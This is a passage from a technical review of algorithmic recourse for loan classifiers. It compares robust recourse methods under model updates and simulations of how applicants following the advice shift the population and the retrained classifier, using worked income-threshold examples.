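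The reverse problem arises on Give Me Some Credit, where approval required a score of only 0.06. One version of PAR in the ablation tests reached 96% validity there with an average score of just 0.15. As in the main comparison, the two methods also used different classifiers and features. PAR may well be more robust than LiCE, but these results are not enough to determine by how much, or whether amortisation is the reason.

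Local repair may remove some of the protection. In the earlier example, PAR's repair shortened the advice from (4, 3) to (4, 2), which lowered the score from 1 to 0. The applicant has less to do, but the shorter advice may fail after a modest update that the longer advice could have withstood.

### Choosing a margin deliberately

An exact solver can also add a margin and choose its size. The earlier calculation assumed an average deficit of 4 points and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The generator reached 95% validity with a margin of 0.82 points, which made its advice 21% more costly than the minimum. Suppose an update then lowers everyone's score by 0.3 points. The table compares three ways to prepare for it.

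| Method | Extra cost | Valid after a fall of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search, no margin | 0% | 0% |
| Generator, margin of 0.82 | 21% | 85% |
| Exact search, margin of 0.3 | 7.5% | 100% |

The solver protects everyone for about a third of the generator's extra cost because it gives each person the same margin, while the generator gives some people a large margin and others none. This assumes that the lender knows how large the update will be. If scores fell by a full point, all of the solver's recommendations would fail, even with a margin of 0.82. The generator's recommendations would still work for the 36% of people whose deficits it had overestimated the most.

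A real update can also change the weights on different features by different amounts. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, look for the recommendation that does best against the worst update within a given limit. Their problem is to

minimise over x' the maximum over θ of [ loss(x'; θ) + λ cost(x, x') ],

where θ is the set of weights after the update and the loss is high when the new classifier would probably refuse x'. They call the quantity in brackets the *price*. It combines the risk of refusal with the effort required, so a price that is twice as high does not mean twice the effort.

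The limit, α, can apply to the total change across all the weights (the L¹ norm) or to each weight separately (the L∞ norm). The second allows a much larger update when there are many features. Suppose α = 0.1 in the loan example and the constant −10 stays fixed. If the limit applies to the total, the worst update changes only the weight on income, the feature with the larger value. That weight falls to 1.9, and the applicant needs an income of (10 − 2)/1.9 ≈ 4.21. If the limit applies to each weight, the weight on savings also falls, to 0.9, and the applicant needs an income of (10 − 1.8)/1.9 ≈ 4.32. Protecting against the worst update therefore raises the cost of the advice by 21% under the first limit and 32% under the second.

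When the total change to the weights is limited, the worst update always puts all of it into one weight, either up or down, so a classifier with d features has only 2d candidates for the worst update. Kyaw and colleagues solve one problem for each candidate and keep the recommendation with the lowest price. They prove that this is optimal for linear classifiers and closely related models such as logistic regression. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues could offer similar protection if the lender required the counterfactual to score at least zero under each of the 2d altered classifiers. That would add 2d linear constraints and keep the limits on what a person can change, whereas the method of Kyaw and colleagues can respect those limits only by adjusting its advice afterwards.

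The experiments with the optimal method used German Credit and 1,159 loans to small businesses in California. With logistic regression on the business loans, a limit of 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the method's average price was 0.32, compared with 1.25 for ROAR, an earlier gradient method, against the same kind of update. So part of the high price researchers had attributed to robustness came from searches that missed better answers. The optimal method also changed fewer features, while ROAR tended to change all of them when cost had a low weight.

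The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, because the method replaces the network with a linear approximation near each applicant. On the business loans, no method reached full validity against the worst updates to a network. The choice of α is also a guess. Kyaw and colleagues tested advice for the business loans on a logistic regression model trained on a later version of the data. Their method did best at high levels of validity, but a version of ROAR did better at lower levels. They suggest that the real update was larger than α allowed.

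A lender can often do better than prepare for the worst update, because it has some idea of how its classifier will change. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) describes a method that lets the lender supply a prediction of its future classifier. If the lender expects the weight on income to rise to 2.1, it can tell the applicant to aim for an income of 3.81 instead of 4. But if the weight stays at 2, that applicant scores −0.38 and is refused again. A parameter β sets how much the method relies on the prediction, from relying on it completely at β = 0 to ignoring it and preparing for the worst update at β = 1.

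Intermediate settings often worked well. Giving up a little of the most cautious advice's protection against the worst update usually allowed a large improvement if the prediction was right. The effort required to follow the advice could rise sharply as validity under the future classifier approached 100%, much as it does when a generator needs an ever larger margin to avoid its own errors.

Neither of these papers compares its method with a trained generator. Both mention RoCourseNet, which trains a classifier and a generator of robust advice together, but exclude it because their own methods take the classifier as given. So it is unclear whether a generator trained for robustness would need a smaller or larger margin than exact search for the same protection. For generators without such training, the case for robustness rests mainly on unintended overshoot, and a lender that wants protection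 can get it with less overshoot by choosing the margin it needs.

### When many people follow the advice

So far we have considered classifiers that change for reasons unrelated to recourse. But if enough people follow the advice, they change the data the lender uses to train its next classifier.

Suppose a lender has 100 good borrowers with an average income of 6 and 100 bad borrowers with an average income of 2, and sets its approval threshold halfway between, at 4. Fifty of the bad borrowers, whose incomes also average 2, are advised to make the smallest increase that would get them approved, and they raise their incomes to exactly 4. If the lender now counts them as good borrowers, the average income of good borrowers falls to 5.33. The average for the remaining bad borrowers is still 2, so the new threshold is 3.67. The next applicants need a smaller increase to be approved, but the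 lender may be accepting people who are less likely to repay.

Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated this process with more realistic classifiers: logistic regression, a neural network and an ensemble of five networks. In each of 50 rounds, they gave recourse to a random 5% of the people the classifier placed in the unfavourable class, moved them to their counterfactuals, and continued training the classifier on the altered data. Nobody new entered the population. They repeated each simulation five times.

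The simulation compared five methods. Wachter's method and DiCE search over the features directly. DiCE produces a varied set of counterfactuals, from which the simulation picked one at random. REVISE and CLUE search over the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder, which should keep their results realistic. Greedy makes changes that increase the classifier's confidence. All five methods run a new search for each person, even though REVISE and CLUE rely on a trained model.

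To measure how far the population had moved, Altmeyer and colleagues used the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares two samples through a similarity function k. The value of k is close to 1 for nearly identical people and close to 0 for very different ones. If a and a' are two people from the original favourable class, and b and b' are two people from the later one, the discrepancy is

average k(a, a') + average k(b, b') − 2 × average k(a, b).

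If the population has not changed, people from different samples are on average as similar as people from the same sample, and the result is about zero. The researchers applied the same measure to the classifier's predicted probabilities to see how much the classifier had changed. They also counted how often the old and new classifiers disagreed, and tracked the F-score on people the simulation had not altered. The F-score is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false approvals and missed good cases.

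Every method shifted both the population and the classifier. In artificial data with overlapping classes, the final classifier classified up to nearly a quarter of people differently from the original. Even the autoencoder methods, which did best there, reduced the F-score by about 5 to 10 percentage points. The real datasets covered borrowers in financial difficulty, credit-card defaults and Californian house prices. The F-score fell most on credit-card defaults, by more than 10 points on average. Effects were generally strongest for logistic regression and for classifiers that were weak to begin with.

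Realistic counterfactuals, which were expected to limit the damage, had mixed results. On the real datasets, the autoencoder methods shifted the features of the favourable class far more than the other methods and did not reduce the shift in the classifier. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders had more trouble learning the structure of real data. If so, amortised generators built on autoencoders, like that of Mahajan and colleagues, might have the same weakness, but the simulations did not include one.

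### Reducing the shift

Altmeyer and colleagues describe these effects as an external cost, one that falls on the lender and on other applicants instead of the person who follows the advice. They propose adding it to the search:

minimise loss + λ₁ × cost to the person + λ₂ × cost to others.

They tested two versions of the last term. *ClaPROAR* penalises counterfactuals that would be hard for the classifier to fit if it were trained on them as favourable cases. The *gravitational* method penalises distance from the average member of the favourable class. A simpler alternative is to require a higher predicted probability before counting a counterfactual as valid.

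In the income example, the gravitational method at full strength would send all fifty people to an income of 6. The threshold and the average income of good borrowers would then stay the same. But a typical person would have to raise their income by 4 instead of 2 to keep the classifier stable for everyone else. It is not obvious that refused applicants should bear this extra burden, and Altmeyer and colleagues do not claim to know how to divide it.

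All three measures reduced the shifts in the artificial data with overlapping classes, and also helped when combined with the autoencoder methods. The benefits were less clear on real data, which the researchers think may be because a smaller share of people received recourse in those simulations. ClaPROAR still limited the fall in accuracy on two of the three real datasets.

The simulations assume that everyone follows the advice and that everyone who follows it really becomes a good case. The results depend largely on the second assumption. In the income example, the threshold falls because the lender adds fifty people with an income of 4 to its list of good borrowers. A real lender would eventually see who repaid. If many of the fifty defaulted, it would start to treat applicants at that income as risky, and the threshold might rise. People who had followed the advice honestly would then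 face a stricter classifier the next time they applied.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses a structural causal model to trace how an action affects both a person's features and the true outcome. For example, paying off debts may make someone more likely to repay the next loan, while a change that only improves their score will not. The paper treats recourse as *performative prediction*, in which people's responses to a classifier alter the data it has to predict. It gives conditions under which the lender can efficiently find a stable solution, one it has no reason to change after people have responded.

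The income example has a stable threshold too. Suppose that each year brings the same mix of people: 100 good borrowers with an average income of 6, 50 people who have raised their income to last year's threshold, and others with an average income of 2. If the lender again counts the 50 as good borrowers, the threshold goes from 4 to 3.67, then to 3.61, and settles at 3.6. Finding such a threshold in practice would be much harder, since the method in the paper assumes that the lender already has the causal model.

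### Whether amortised advice makes the shift larger

Majumdar and Valera compared how the simulated Loan population would change if everyone followed CARMA's advice or the oracle's. CARMA generally produced larger shifts, except in the loan amount. Both methods raised income and savings, CARMA by more, and neither changed education much. For the loan amount, CARMA recommended a modest cut to most people, while the oracle recommended a large cut to some.

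This measures only the first step of the process, because nobody retrained the classifier on the altered population. A larger shift in people's features need not cause a larger shift in the classifier. In the income example, suppose a generator overshoots and sends the fifty people to 4.5 instead of 4. They move further, but the classifier moves less, because its new threshold is 3.75 instead of 3.67. The overshoot has the same effect as the higher probability requirement that Altmeyer and colleagues tested, so amortised advice could make the classifier more stable while requiring more of each applicant. The opposite could happen if the generator sends people to unusual combinations of features. A simulation that compared a trained generator with an exact solver over the same rounds of classifier retraining could show which happens.

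Speed affects where people end up only if it lets the lender advise more of them before the next update. If only ten people in the income example had followed the advice, the threshold would have fallen to 3.91 instead of 3.67. In the simulations too, shifts appeared after a few rounds and grew as more people moved. A lender that would otherwise offer recourse to only a few customers may therefore cause a larger shift by adopting a generator. But if the lender updates its classifier once a year and a solver could advise the same people overnight, the generator's speed makes no difference to the shift.

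The number of people advised matters even if the classifier never changes, because a lender has limited money. Suppose it can fund 120 loans, and the 100 original good borrowers all rank above the fifty people who have just reached an income of 4. It can accept only twenty of the fifty, and will refuse the other thirty even though their advice was valid when they received it. Advising all fifty to clear the threshold by a larger margin would not let the lender fund more loans. Whichever method it used to produce the advice, the lender could avoid these refusals by counting the people it advises and stopping when it could not fund any more.
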